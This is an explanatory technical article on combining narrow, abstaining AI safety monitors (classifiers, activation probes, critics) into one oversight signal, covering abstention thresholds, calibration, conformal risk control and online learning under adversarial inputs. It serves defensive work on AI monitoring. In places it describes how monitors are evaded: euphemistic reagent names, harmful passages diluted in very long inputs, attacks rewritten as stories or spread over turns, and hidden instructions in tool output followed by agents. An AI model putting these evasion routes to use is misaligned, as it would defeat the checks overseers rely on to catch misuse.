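# Combining abstaining specialist monitors into a single oversight signal

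## What an abstaining monitor is and what combining monitors requires

AI developers train AI systems to avoid doing harm, and they also run monitors, which are automatic checks that score a system's input, output or internal state for a problem. Many monitors cover only one kind of problem, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and abstain on everything else, meaning that they give no verdict. Abstaining is different from judging an input harmless, and much of the difficulty in combining several narrow monitors into one oversight signal comes from that difference. The signal can be an estimated probability that something is wrong, or a decision to let an exchange through, block it or send it to a person.

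### Classifiers, probes and critics

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to detect misuse: classifiers that output a probability of harm, methods that use the model's internal activations, and manual audits of what the model wrote.

A classifier takes text and returns a score for one category. Anthropic runs one for biology on its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company trains this classifier on data that follow written rules separating permitted biology from safeguarded biology. When the classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, then rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut these biology fallbacks by about 85%.

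A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind computes

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

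where $x_j$ is the activation vector for token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $w$ is a vector of weights learned from labelled examples. A further step squashes $f(S)$ into a score between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study is more elaborate. It averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so that a long harmless context does not dilute one harmful passage. Probes are cheap because the monitored model computes the activations anyway: this one costs less than a ten-thousandth of what a language-model classifier costs. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 8.58% of short attacks. It did much worse on attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, missing 42.46% of them.

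A critic is a language model asked to find faults in another model's output. Suppose the assistant writes a function that deletes old log files. A code critic might reply that the function never checks the file path, so a crafted name could delete files outside the log folder. It might rate the fault 0.8 out of 1. A person can check the critic's explanation against the code, whereas a probe gives only a score. However, using a critic requires another run of a language model for every output.

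### Why developers build narrow monitors

The best evidence that specialization helps accuracy comes from research on detecting deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B model with different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, many aimed at a particular type of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. They tested the probes on ten datasets and measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A generic probe averaged 0.689. The best single probe for all ten datasets averaged 0.721, and the best type-specific probe for each dataset averaged 0.797.

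The gain varied widely. When a model lied under pressure about facts it knew, the generic probe scored 0.374, which is below chance, and a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. In a game where the model was instructed to lie, the generic probe already scored 0.984, and using a matched probe added almost nothing.

The 0.797 is a ceiling, since Natarajan and colleagues picked the matched probe for each dataset after seeing how all the probes did on it. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that matching can also work in advance if someone knows which type of deception to expect. In deployment, nobody labels the type of deception in each input, so a set of narrow probes needs a way, such as abstention, to identify which of them is competent on that input.

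Separate monitors also have practical advantages. Harmless security questions resemble attacks so closely that Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label examples of both, and such experts would be little help in labelling virology examples. Separate monitors also let a developer change the boundary for one domain at a time, as Anthropic did for biology. Its newest public model still has separate cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

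### One stream and four monitors

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, and four monitors check them. A biology classifier gives a verdict only when a conversation concerns organisms, toxins or disease. A cyber-misuse probe gives a verdict only on conversations about computer security, and not when its score falls in an uncertain middle range. A code critic gives a verdict only when the assistant has written code. A general judge, a language model prompted to judge whether anything in the exchange looks wrong, always gives a verdict. The combined signal estimates whether a careful reviewer who read the whole exchange would have stopped it.

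Suppose a user asks for a script that finds unpatched machines on a hospital's network. The biology classifier abstains, the probe gives 0.7, the critic 0.1 and the judge 0.3. The critic's low score reflects the quality of the code, and a well-written scanner is just as useful to an attacker, so the 0.1 is not straightforward evidence against the probe's 0.7. Each monitor measures something different, and whoever builds the combiner (the rule that turns the scores into one) has to work out how strongly each score predicts the shared outcome.

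### Three meanings of silence

A monitor can abstain because the input lies outside its domain. The biology classifier's abstention on the hospital script doesn't change the probability of a cyberattack. At most it rules out biological misuse, and only if the input was correctly classified as "not biology". Attackers target that classification step. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that adversaries got models to refer to chemical reagents as food flavorings, which defeated classifiers that checked the output without the prompt. If a chemistry monitor abstained on such a text because it looked like cooking, it would miss an input it was meant to catch.

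A monitor can also abstain because its result is inconclusive, and this often indicates a higher risk of harm. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is harmful overall, but one in five is harmful when the probe's score falls in its uncertain range. Recording the conversations in that range as "harmless" would ignore that they are twenty times as likely to be harmful as the average conversation. Kramár and colleagues pass such cases to a language model instead.

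Finally, the monitor may have crashed, timed out or never run. A probe may also stop working when developers update the model it reads, because the activations change. If such failures happen at random, the missing output carries no information about the conversation, but if a user can cause them, for example by sending an input so large that the monitor times out, the missing output is a reason for suspicion.

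None of the three means "harmless", but software can easily treat them that way by storing a missing score as 0. Suppose the biology classifier gives 0.9, the judge gives 0.3 and the other two monitors abstain. The average of the two scores is 0.6, but it drops to 0.3 if the missing scores are filled in with zeros. Filling in 0.5 can instead make the average too high. If the judge gives 0.01 to a chat about gardening and the three monitors that abstained count as 0.5 each, the average is 0.38 and the chat looks alarming. A safer design stores a status with each score (scored, outside domain, unsure, failed) and lets the combiner treat each status differently.

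The opposite fault, giving verdicts when the monitor should abstain, is harder to spot. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that had been trained only on short inputs. It labelled nearly all very long inputs "harmless", so it raised no false alarms on them, which looks excellent, but it missed 87.88% of the attacks. A combiner that trusted those verdicts would have done worse than one that received no verdict from the probe.

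### Measuring a monitor that sometimes abstains

The examples below use one invented day of data for the cyber-misuse probe. The probe gives a verdict on 2,000 of the day's 10,000 conversations. Among those, it flags 30 of the 40 attacks and 49 of the 1,960 harmless conversations.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | A harmless input that the monitor flags | 49 of 1,960 harmless conversations, a rate of 2.5% |
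| Miss (false negative) | A harmful input that the monitor passes as harmless | 10 of 40 attacks, a rate of 25% |
| Coverage | The share of inputs on which the monitor speaks | 2,000 of 10,000, or 20% |
| Selective risk | The error rate on only the inputs where the monitor speaks | (49 + 10) / 2,000 = 2.95% |
| Log-odds | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$ | $p = 0.9$ gives 2.20, and $p = 0.5$ gives 0 |
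| Log loss | Minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the score gave to what happened | A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the conversation was harmful and 2.30 if it was harmless |
| Regret | The combined signal's total loss minus a benchmark's over the same rounds | 210 − 200 = 10 |
| Per-specialist regret | Regret against one monitor, counted only on the rounds when it speaks | 95 − 90 = 5 over the probe's 2,000 rounds |

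Because attacks are rare, a monitor that called all 2,000 conversations harmless would have an error rate of 2%, which is lower than a selective risk of 2.95%. Errors therefore need weights that reflect how serious each kind is. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false positive on ordinary traffic at 50, a miss at 5, and a false positive on a harmless request that resembles an attack at 2. Someone more worried about attacks would choose other weights and might prefer a different probe.

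Selective risk also leaves out the cases where the monitor abstains. If the 8,000 conversations where the probe abstained include another 20 attacks, the probe has flagged only 30 of the day's 60 attacks, but its selective risk is still 2.95%.

Log loss suits scores better than a count of right and wrong verdicts because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Regret is useful when future inputs may not resemble past ones. The foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2026) explains that when the data may come from any source, even a hostile one, an algorithm's expected error has no fixed meaning, but its losses can still be compared with a benchmark's on the same sequence.

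### The online protocol and where it came from

A combiner that learns as it runs repeats the same round for every input:

1. An input arrives, here a conversation.
2. Some monitors speak, each with a score. The others abstain.
3. The combiner turns the available scores into one score, before anyone knows the outcome.
4. The outcome may become known, for instance because a reviewer reads the conversation.
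5. If it does, the combiner computes the loss of its own score and of each monitor that spoke, and changes the weights of those monitors. A monitor that abstained incurs no loss and keeps its weight.

This framework predates AI oversight by decades. It grew out of work in the 1990s on predicting the place, length, start time and weekday of meetings in a user's calendar. In *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, Blum (1997) created a small predictor for each pair of facts about a meeting, such as "the event is a meeting and the attendee is a graduate student". Each predictor abstained unless both facts held, in which case it predicted the most common result of the last five such occasions. Blum called these predictors specialists. By the end of one user's 1,685 events, the largest version had 59,731 specialists, of which only 561 made a prediction on any one event.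 A version using a smaller set of facts took a weighted vote among the specialists that did not abstain, and it predicted the location correctly 75% of the time, compared with 64% for the existing system.

In 1997, Freund, Schapire and colleagues turned Blum's idea into a general theory in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. Their motivating example was sorting news articles into categories, with a specialist for each word that predicts only when that word appears in the article. They call a specialist awake when it predicts and asleep when it abstains, and much of the later literature uses the term "sleeping experts". Online learning usually compares an algorithm with the single best expert, but there may be no specialist that is awake on every round. Freund and colleagues therefore compare the algorithm instead with the best fixed mixture of specialists, whose weights are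 rescaled on each round to include only those that are awake.

The theory of specialists makes no statistical assumptions. An adversary may choose which specialists are awake, what they predict and what the outcome is. But the theory assumes that the learner sees the outcome on every round, which is rarely true for a monitored assistant. The foreword to Orabona's book gives the example of a spam filter that gets user feedback only on the emails it let through. Oversight teams often have the reverse problem, since reviewers mostly read what the monitors flagged.

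### Four decisions

Anyone who builds a combined signal must first decide when each monitor abstains. A narrow domain and a wide uncertain range lower both a monitor's selective risk and its coverage, so the setting for the cyber probe depends on what else can handle the conversations it abstains on.

The builder also has to decide how to weight the verdicts of the monitors that don't abstain. The weights can stay fixed or change with outcomes, and they can matter a great deal. When Blum froze all weights at 1, average accuracy for the first user fell from 63% to 52%. A monitor's value also depends on the monitors it is combined with. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes seem to pick up signals that separate text classifiers miss, which makes a probe more valuable beside such a classifier than its own accuracy would suggest.

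On some inputs, every specialist may abstain. Blum needed a default for that case but never used it after the first event, because every later meeting matched at least one specialist. Attackers, unlike calendar users, look for inputs that no specialist covers. In the four-monitor stream, the general judge never abstains, so formally the case never arises. But the judge also scores inputs it isn't competent to assess, such as an obscure chemistry question it cannot follow, and the combiner receives those scores too.

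The last decision is how to test the combined system, because good results for each monitor do not guarantee a good system. Cunningham and colleagues ran their complete system of probe and classifiers silently on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, and had people attack it for more than 1,700 hours. Both tests evaluated the combined decision, including any failures in how the parts fit together.

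## Deciding when a monitor should abstain

A monitor that abstains more often makes fewer mistakes but leaves more work to more expensive checks. A developer who assigns a numerical penalty to each outcome can find the best balance with a short calculation.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a monitor estimates the probability $p$ that an input is harmful. It can pass the input, flag it, or abstain and escalate it to a reviewer, who may be a person or a larger model. Passing a harmful input costs $M$, flagging a harmless one costs $F$, and escalating costs $c$. If the reviewer is always right, the expected cost is $pM$ for passing, $(1-p)F$ for flagging and $c$ for escalating. Escalating is therefore cheapest when

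$$\frac{c}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{F}$$

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analyzed classifiers that can reject an input.

With $M = 1000$, $F = 10$ and $c = 1$, the monitor should pass inputs below 0.001, flag those above 0.9 and abstain in between. The cyber-misuse probe gave the hospital script from the previous section a score of 0.7. If that score is a true probability, the expected loss is 700 for passing the script, 3 for flagging it and 1 for escalating it. A monitor that couldn't abstain would flag everything above $F/(M+F)$, or about 0.0099, which includes most of the abstention band. Abstaining stops being worthwhile once $c$ exceeds $MF/(M+F)$, here about 9.9, which is nearly $F$.

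The upper threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer misses one harmful input in ten, the expected loss from escalating rises from 1 to $1 + 100p$, and flagging has the lower expected loss once $p$ exceeds about 0.08. The lower threshold barely changes.

When several monitors work together, $c$ is the cost of whatever happens after one of them abstains. The same probe should abstain more readily if a competent general judge also reads the conversation than if the only backup is an overworked review team. Chow's rule applies only to inconclusive results. A monitor should abstain on any input outside its domain regardless of $p$, because $p$ means little there.

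### What miscalibration does

Chow's rule works only if $p$ is calibrated, meaning that a fifth of the inputs scored 0.2 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. Suppose an overconfident monitor reports log-odds twice as far from zero as they should be. An input with a 3% chance of being harmful then gets a score just under 0.001, so the monitor passes it at an expected cost of 30, when abstaining would cost 1. The monitor also flags every input whose true probability of being harmful is above 0.75, at an expected cost of at most 2.5. The distortion does far more damage at low scores because passing a harmful input costs more than flagging a harmless one.

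An underconfident monitor instead wastes effort on needless escalations. If it halves the log-odds, it escalates everything with a true risk above about one in a million, which would be nearly all traffic.

Probes are especially likely to be miscalibrated because developers train them on a mix of inputs unlike real traffic. In the training set that Kramár and colleagues list for their Gemini probes, 1,969 of 3,175 examples were attacks. A developer who knows the real share of attacks can adjust for the difference, but checking the adjusted scores near 0.001 takes a lot of labelling. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 passed inputs is harmful, a developer would have to review about 3,000 of them and find none harmful. Developers therefore often use the scores to rank inputs and set the thresholds on labelled examples held out of training.

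### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots a monitor's selective risk against its coverage for every possible threshold. The cyber probe in the previous section gave 2,000 verdicts on 10,000 conversations and made 59 errors. Suppose its developer widens the uncertain range, so that the least confident verdicts disappear first:

| Verdicts | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | 95% upper bound |
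|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 59 | 2.95% | 3.7% |
| 1,500 | 15% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The upper bound allows for luck: it is the highest true error rate that is still plausible given the number of errors.

The curve slopes this way only if errors are more common among the less confident verdicts. Natarajan and colleagues tested a generic deception probe that did worse than chance at ranking lies told under pressure, so dropping its least confident verdicts might not have helped.

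Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that looks best is also risky, since one may look good by luck. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a remedy called Learn-then-Test. For each candidate threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that the true risk exceeds the limit, and accepts the threshold only if the upper bound on the risk is below the limit. The developer can either split the permitted chance of failure among all the candidates, or fix the order of testing in advance and stop at the first threshold that fails. With a fixed order, every test can use the full permitted chance.

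With a limit of 2%, the developer of the cyber probe would start with the strictest setting, which gives 1,000 verdicts, accept it, then accept the setting that gives 1,500 and stop at the one that gives 2,000. The procedure remains valid even if selective risk rises and falls as the threshold moves, which can happen because the threshold changes both the number of errors and the number of verdicts.

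### Risk-controlled monitors for language models

A developer may prefer to limit the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a simple monitor of this kind. A separate model, the verifier, gives a safety score after each step of a language model's output, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. To choose $\lambda$ by conformal risk control, the developer collects $n$ outputs known to be safe and takes the largest $\lambda$ for which

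$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of those outputs that would trigger an alarm and $\epsilon$ is the limit on false positives. In effect, the formula counts the next output as a false positive in advance. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, $\lambda$ may trigger on four of them.

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that violates the limit. A stricter version replaces the left side with an upper confidence bound, so the limit holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. An exact binomial bound would allow only one false positive among the 99 outputs instead of four.

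Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematics and on harmful conversations. In the mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct solved problems step by step, and a verifier scored whether each solution was still on track. Haiku got 90% of the problems right and Mistral got 26%. The harmful conversations came from two datasets. In Anthropic's Red Teaming data, people try over several turns to provoke harmful answers, and the safety classifier Llama Guard scored each turn. FineHarm contains single exchanges, which a small model trained for the purpose scored token by token.

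The comparison was with e-valuator, a method that Sadhuka and colleagues published in 2025. It uses the whole history of scores. At each step it estimates how much more likely that history would be if the output were going to fail than if it were going to succeed, and it raises an alarm when the ratio becomes large. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the results at a false-positive limit of 20%:

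| Test | Failures caught, single threshold | Failures caught, e-valuator | Share of output seen before alarm, single threshold | Share of output seen before alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The single threshold did about as well as the more complicated method except on the Red Teaming conversations, where it raised alarms earlier but caught far fewer failures. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with Mistral's confidence in its own words, which takes no extra computation, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to about 50%.

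All of these limits are much too loose for a deployed assistant. At 20%, the stream of 10,000 conversations a day would produce nearly 2,000 false positives.

The same method can limit misses if the developer calibrates on outputs known to be harmful and takes the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies the bound. E-valuator does not guarantee a limit on misses. Limiting misses to a low level made false positives common, and the obvious solution is to use two thresholds and abstain between them. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses two thresholds in a similar way to decide when a reasoning model should stop working on a problem. One stops the model when its answer is probably right, the other stops it when the problem is probably unsolvable, and each has its own risk limit.

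A monitor that scores harm could abstain when a score falls between two thresholds, with the lower set so that it passes at most 5% of attacks and the upper set so that it flags at most 1% of harmless inputs. The gap between the thresholds is wider when the scores of harmful and harmless inputs overlap more, so a monitor that separates them better abstains less.

### When a calibrated threshold fails

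These guarantees require future inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one test, an agent read tool output containing a hidden malicious instruction, and the probe predicted whether the agent would carry it out. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds that should have kept the false-positive rate below 10%. On new cases, the rate was 18.7% for the probe and 20.0% for the probe combined with a text-based monitor. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, a rate as high as the probe's would have had a probability of about 0.2%.

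Another probe in that test had an AUC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for 5% false positives, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once in ten attempts. AUC averages over all thresholds, whereas a threshold this strict depends only on the few highest-scoring harmless cases. The sample was small, and the probes did better on a set of high-stakes requests, where adding one to a word-based classifier raised detection from 38% to 64% at the same false-positive rate.

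The number of calibration cases also limits the false-positive rate a developer can certify. Certifying a rate below $\alpha$ with failure probability $\delta$ takes at least $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\alpha)$ independent harmless cases. At 95% confidence, a 5% limit takes 59 cases and a 1% limit takes 299. Repeated attempts at one task count as a single case. In a test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, so could not certify any threshold.

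False positives also accumulate over a long task. If a monitor checks an agent ten times and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. The developer therefore has to decide whether the limit on false positives applies to each check or to each task.

Developers can watch for trouble after deployment. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, propose a statistical test that runs continuously and detects when the error rate has broken its limit. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the system after every outcome instead:

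$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the level of caution, $\ell_t$ is 1 if something went wrong and 0 if not, $\alpha$ is the target failure rate and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 5%, one failure raises caution by as much as 19 safe rounds lower it. The long-run failure rate stays at or below the target even if an adversary chooses the inputs. This guarantee requires a setting cautious enough to be safe, such as escalating everything, and someone to observe every failure. Missed attacks often go unnoticed, so the method is easier to apply to false positives.

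### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds as part of work that informed the misuse probes Google now runs on Gemini. For an input $S$ with probe score $f(S)$, the cascade gives

$$\text{verdict}(S) = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f(S) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f(S) < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f(S) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

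The search for good thresholds starts from a cascade that sends every input to the language model. It then hands inputs back to the probe, working inwards from the lowest and highest scores. Each input handed back saves one call to the language model and changes the weighted error. The choices at the two ends don't affect each other, so the search can begin with the savings that add least to the error, at either end. This gives the lowest error available for each number of language model calls.

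Switching at random between two pairs of thresholds can achieve costs between those of the two pairs. However, Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit the randomness by resending a blocked request until it gets through.

The cascade with the lowest error deferred about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 3% according to an appendix). A cascade also beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. If all inputs were equally long, deferring 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every input, so either the deferred inputs were shorter than average or the cheaper cascade deferred fewer of them. The error bars are wide enough that the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash, but the cost saving is much less doubtful.

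If Flash were always right, sending it more inputs would never increase the error. In fact the error rose again beyond the best setting, because Flash makes mistakes that the probe doesn't:

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless short requests that resemble attacks | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Flags ordinary long inputs | 1.23% | 0.7% |
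| Misses short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses long attacks | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Misses attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's safety measures. The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks, but Flash did much better on attacks rewritten as stories or spread over a conversation. Deferral helps with those attacks only if the probe's score falls in the uncertain range, because a story that the probe confidently scores as harmless is never sent to Flash. Anthropic's production system, which the next section describes, also puts a monitor that needs little compute in front of one that needs more.

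The study's other main finding was that probes trained on short inputs can fail badly on long ones. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long test inputs were requests placed before, after or inside large amounts of computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 9.98% of the short attacks and the 87.88% of long ones reported in the previous section.

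Averaging explains much of the failure. A harmful passage of 100 tokens makes up a tenth of a 1,000-token input but only a ten-thousandth of a million-token one. Using the highest token scores avoids this dilution, but a million harmless tokens will usually include a few that look suspicious. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs. The selected probe used ten-token windows as a compromise between averaging and taking the highest scores. An attention probe trained on long inputs also worked. It missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of ordinary long inputs, but training on long inputs was 22 times as expensive.

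A pair of thresholds calibrated on short inputs would have protected against this only where the diluted scores happened to fall between them. A length check would be more reliable. The monitor can abstain, regardless of its score, when an input is much longer than anything in the calibration data. Similar checks could cover languages or file types missing from the calibration data.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

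Attackers adapt to whatever rule a monitor uses. An automated search for jailbreaks by Kramár and colleagues sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. Calibrating a monitor on past traffic cannot prepare it for such inputs.

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, proposed a model for a stream that mixes ordinary inputs with ones an adversary has chosen. Before the stream begins, the adversary picks the distribution of ordinary inputs and a target rule $f^*$, which labels every possible input as harmful or harmless and belongs to a class that the learner knows. Each of the $T$ rounds then goes as follows:

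1. The adversary either lets the next ordinary input through or injects one of its own.
2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and predicts a label or abstains.
3. The learner sees the true label, which always agrees with $f^*$.

The learner's error is

$$\text{mistakes on all rounds} + \text{abstentions on ordinary rounds}$$

Abstaining on an injected input does no harm, because it only means that a reviewer reads an attacker's strange message. But a monitor that constantly escalated normal conversations would be useless.

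Suppose each input has a score between 0 and 1 and is harmful if the score is at or above some unknown cutoff. A learner can store the highest score known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful. If it abstains whenever a new score falls in the gap between them, it never makes a mistake. After $n$ ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one falls in the gap is at most about $2/n$, because only the two inputs on either side of the cutoff define the gap. Injected inputs can only shrink the gap. The expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs over $T$ inputs therefore grows like $2\ln T$, which is about 18 for $T = 10{,}000$. A learner that can't abstain could be wrong repeatedly, since the adversary can keep choosing scores inside the gap.

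For more complicated classes, a learner this cautious can end up abstaining on almost everything. For instance, if harmful scores could form several separate intervals, a new interval could lie between any two harmless examples. The learner therefore has to guess sometimes, and choose its guesses so that it learns a lot from each wrong one.

### How one algorithm limits both kinds of error

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, published an algorithm that does this when the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. It measures how much uncertainty remains in the set $V$ of rules that are still possible:

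$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V)$$

Here $\rho_k(V)$ is the probability that, for $k$ random ordinary inputs, the rules in $V$ still allow every combination of labels. The number $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs for which every combination is possible at the start. For a single cutoff, $d = 1$. The parameter $\beta$ sets the balance between mistakes and abstentions.

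For each new input, the algorithm computes what $\Theta$ would become if the input were harmful and what it would become if the input were harmless. If both values are more than three-quarters of the current $\Theta$, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value. If that prediction is wrong, $\Theta$ falls to the smaller value, so every mistake removes at least a quarter of the remaining uncertainty.

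With a single cutoff, $\Theta$ is $1 + \beta w$, where $w$ is the share of ordinary traffic that falls in the gap. Suppose $\beta = 10{,}000$ and $w = 0.2$. Then $\Theta$ is 2,001. A new input arrives with three-quarters of the gap's traffic below it and one-quarter above. If the input is harmful, the cutoff must lie at or below it, and $\Theta$ falls to 1,501. If the input is harmless, $\Theta$ falls to 501. The algorithm predicts "harmful", and if that is wrong, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its former size. The algorithm abstains only when the gap contains less than one ten-thousandth of ordinary traffic, so it rarely abstains on ordinary inputs.

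Since $\Theta$ starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

$$\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

The expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most $2T/\beta$. Setting $\beta = T = 10{,}000$ for a single cutoff gives at most 32 mistakes and two abstentions on ordinary inputs, however many inputs the adversary injects. Goel and colleagues earlier proved bounds of $d^2\log T$ mistakes and $6d$ abstentions for an algorithm that tracked one value of $k$ at a time.

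These bounds are useful only for simple classes. A linear probe that reads 1,000 activation values has a VC dimension of 1,001. Over a million rounds, the formula allows it about 48,000 mistakes. If 1% of the inputs were attacks, the probe could miss all 10,000 without exceeding the bound.

### The price of not knowing ordinary traffic

A developer has samples of past traffic but doesn't know its exact distribution, and in this model the learner can't tell which inputs in the stream are ordinary. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, February 2026) proves that, even for some classes with a VC dimension of 1, every learner that doesn't know the distribution can be forced into a total error of order $\sqrt{T}$. With a known distribution, the error grows only like $\log T$.

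In the proof, the adversary divides the stream into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks and draws each block from a different source. One source, chosen at random, is the ordinary traffic, and the learner can't tell which from the inputs. Within a block, roughly one in $\sqrt{T}$ of the possible inputs is harmful, and earlier blocks don't help the learner identify which. If the learner abstains, it has about a 1 in $\sqrt{T}$ chance of doing so on an ordinary input. If it predicts, its chance of a mistake is of the same order. Over $T$ rounds, either choice adds up to an error of order $\sqrt{T}$.

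In the same month, Yu and Blanchard (2026) showed in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* that a learner can still keep its error to a vanishing share of rounds for every class with a finite VC dimension if the adversary fixes its injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then showed that, in that setting, a learner can keep its mistakes to order $T^{\alpha}$ and its expected abstentions on ordinary inputs to order $dT^{1-\alpha}$ for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$. For some classes, no learner can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor.

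With $d = 10$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, and ignoring constants, the learner makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds and abstains on 10,000 ordinary inputs. Cutting the mistakes to about 32 raises those abstentions to about 316,000, nearly a third of the stream.

The algorithm that achieves this counts groups of past inputs whose labels the rest of the history does not determine. It uses raw counts because an adversary could distort frequencies by injecting many copies of an old input.

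An adversary that adapts to the learner's decisions is harder to handle. For linear classifiers on $p$ features, the bounds on both mistakes and abstentions include a term of order $p^5\log^5 T$. With 1,000 activation values as features, $p^5$ alone is $10^{15}$, far more than the number of conversations any assistant has.

### Assumptions that real oversight breaks

All of these results assume that a fixed rule from a known class determines every label. But reviewers disagree about what is harmful, and developers change their policies, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its rules on biology. If a reviewer marks even one harmful conversation with a score of 0.9 as harmless, the cautious learner rules out cutoffs of 0.9 or lower and from then on passes everything that scores below 0.9. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the model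 to noisy labels by replacing the fixed rule with a probability that each input is harmful.

In the basic model, the learner also sees the true label after every round. Blanchard and colleagues show that a learner can do nearly as well when the labels are hidden after it abstains. In oversight, the hidden labels are usually those of the conversations that the monitor passed instead. The algorithm with the three-quarters rule updates its set of possible rules only after a mistake. If it passes an attack and nobody notices, it learns nothing, and the attacker can repeat the attack.

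Finally, each escalation of an attacker's input adds a penalty of $c$, and an attacker who sends thousands of odd but harmless messages can use up the reviewers' time. If the team responds by narrowing the range in which the monitor abstains, the monitor has to decide more of the attacker's inputs on its own.

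## Combining the scores with fixed weights

After each monitor gives a score or abstains, the combiner turns the results into one number. The simplest combiners use weights that stay the same until a developer changes them. A developer with enough labelled conversations can calculate good weights, including one for each monitor's abstention.

### Putting the scores on one scale

A probe's 0.7 and a critic's 0.1 measure different things, so averaging them makes little sense. Each can be converted to a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among harmful conversations than among harmless ones. A ratio above 1 is evidence of harm, one below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence either way.

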